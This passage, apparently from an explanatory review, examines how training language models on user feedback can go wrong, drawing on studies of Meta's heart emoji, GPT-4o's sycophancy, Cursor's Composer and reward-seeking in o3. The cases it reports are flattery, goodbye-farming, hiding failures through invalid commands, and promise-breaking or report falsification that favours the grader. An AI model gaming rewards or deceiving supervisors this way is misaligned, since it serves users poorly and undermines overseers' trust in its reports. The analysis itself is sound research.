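Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite answers that users had complained about, using the complaints as guidance, and then trained it to prefer the rewrites. An AI judge that knew each user's history preferred the model's answers far more often after this training. Ten human participants also preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72.6% of comparisons. But the gain on the user-based test was 23.4 points with a filter that removed poor training examples and 2.5 without it. The filter relied on reward models trained on other data, so most of the improvement depended on a judgment that didn't come from the users' messages.

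They also simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, without correcting it. Training on 10,000 such conversations raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. This agrees with the theory of language feedback, in which knowing the position of a mistake greatly reduces the search.

The content of complaints can also mislead. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. With data from WildChat, using the complaints raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they suggest is that the training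 taught the models to guess at unspoken wishes, which is harmful when the request already states what the user wants.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses no separate judge. Once the user replies, the model recalculates how likely each word of its own answer was, this time taking the reply into account. Training then shifts the probability of each word in the same direction as that change. After training on about 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback, an eight-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmark measures. For example, it rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, it reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

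Gains also depend on the task. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines a simulated user's reaction to each step with a check on whether the agent completed the task. Average performance across nine domains improved, but the gains were concentrated in telecom support, where reactions were very informative, and performance fell in some other domains.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained its coding model, Composer, on users' live reactions and released a new version as often as every five hours. In the company's account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Both figures come from real users, but dissatisfied follow-ups are close to what the company trained the model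 to avoid, so their decline isn't independent evidence that users were better served.

### More hearts, less help

A signal that predicts user satisfaction well can stop doing so once a developer trains a model to increase it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers received one, but new users who gave more hearts were more likely to return the following week. The researchers also trained a model to predict hearts and used it to rank ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to get hearts. Its ranking matched users' later ranking almost exactly (a correlation of 0.95).

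They then rewarded the chatbot for predicted hearts, as well as for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting versions on users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

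Users often give a heart as they close a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In every 100,000 answers, the last version received about 28 more hearts and said "bye" about 2,080 more times, sometimes to users who had just greeted it. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the theory's terms, the goals "end the conversation warmly" and "help the user" produced similar feedback in the old data but called for different actions.

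OpenAI had a more serious failure with GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

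Offline tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the trial results. A larger trial with the same measurements might have looked just as good, because a user who wants to hear agreement and one who wants sound advice may both approve of a flattering answer when they read it. This account is OpenAI's early assessment of several changes made together, and it doesn't isolate how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

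### Pleasing the grader

Training can also leave open which goal the model itself has learned. Suppose an automated grader scores a model's answers during training. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model whose goal is a high score behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its users or developers intend, so more training of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from the developers'. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developers prefer its opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The model is seeking reward to the extent that both copies behave as the grader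 prefers. Describing only the grader's preference didn't work, because models inferred that users and developers shared it.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its work only by breaking the promise.

| Version | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
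|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model could falsify a report. They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

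The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, and the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. The method also isn't perfectly calibrated. It identified most of the models trained to please a particular party, but on three of four evaluations it measured a model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this result to weak training of that model. Even so, the comparison between early and late versions is strong evidence that the same rewards can come to support an unintended goal.

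### Precautions and their limits

A designer should keep a way for the system to ask questions that users can answer with little effort, but the training reward must include the loss from asking. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits the model made, and asking a question carried no risk of a bad edit, so the model learned to put off risky edits by asking. This is the running example at c = 0, where asking is always best. The model's editing rate would have fallen steeply if Jackson and colleagues had not noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. The chatbot trained on hearts instead asked too little, because questions kept conversations open. Neither system learned from its users' reactions alone how many questions to ask.

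Before training, a designer can also list pairs of goals that call for different actions and check whether any signal distinguishes them. In the coding example, the test results do not. For a chatbot, one pair should be "be agreeable" and "be helpful". If no signal distinguishes a pair, the designer needs to add one, such as an expert review or a question a week later about whether the advice worked. The check covers only the goals on the list. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release an update measured it.

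According to the theory of interaction-grounded learning, a learner should have a baseline that is known to be bad, because comparing against it can show which signals mean approval. A single bad baseline may not be enough for a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that users give a thumbs-up to 5% of good answers, 1% of answers meant for someone else's question and 8% of flattering but wrong answers. Comparing the good answers with the mismatched ones correctly shows that a thumbs-up usually means approval, but a model that maximises thumbs-ups will still learn to flatter. Adding flattering wrong answers to the baseline would expose the problem, but only if someone other than the user can recognise them as wrong. To spare real users, the developer might show the bad answers to paid testers, but their reactions may differ from those of real users.

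When a system cannot tell which of several goals the user has, it should prefer actions that are tolerable under all of them. A coding agent that cannot ask the user loses at most 0.2 per task by always making the full repair, compared with up to 1 for the narrow patch. Refusing every doubtful task is not cautious in this sense, because it leaves the user without help. The system should also avoid changes the user cannot reverse. The same reasoning applies to the developer. OpenAI was able to return to the previous version of GPT‑4o within about a day, and it has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when user trials look good.

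### What the theorems leave out

Most of the theorems assume that users don't change in response to the system. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more textual feedback once they know that a model learns from it. That could make the feedback more informative, but people might also exaggerate their complaints to get their way, or repeat praise to steer a model towards answers it should refuse. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts at manipulation. Because users can change how they give feedback, a feedback matrix estimated from past conversations may be wrong for new ones.

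Users' goals also change. Suppose a user has given 250 replies that are right 80% of the time, and then starts to want the opposite. A learner that gives all replies equal weight needs about 250 more before the new evidence outweighs the old. One that uses only the last 50 replies switches to the new goal after about 25, but a few mistaken replies can mislead it more easily. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the model adapted quickly when a simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions. When new preferences were added to the old ones, it kept what it had learned. Regret against one fixed choice doesn't measure how well a learner adapts to such changes.

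A deployed system can also influence which feedback reaches its developer. Composer's training at first left out any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a software tool. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty, much like the learner that crossed the harmful grid cells unmonitored. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures. Similarly, a chatbot that ends conversations early will receive fewer complaints whether or not it has helped. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to notice than a simulated benchmark does, but this is true only of failures that users can see and care enough to report.

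Prior knowledge helps the system. The least favourable results concern learners that treat every goal on the list as possible, whereas a pretrained language model has already learned a good deal about what people usually mean. If 90% of users who report a crash want it fixed, the full repair in the illustration has an average loss of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for asking a question, so the agent should repair the program without asking. Asking is better only when the share falls below 75%.

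But a generalization about most users can be wrong about a particular one. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that about 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers that a beginner could follow. An assistant that always followed the majority preference would fail the second group, and if those users rarely complained, the feedback might never reveal the failure. Pretraining can also add candidate goals, such as pleasing a grader. A model can pursue that goal only if it has learned something about how developers grade models, and Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to understand their graders better.
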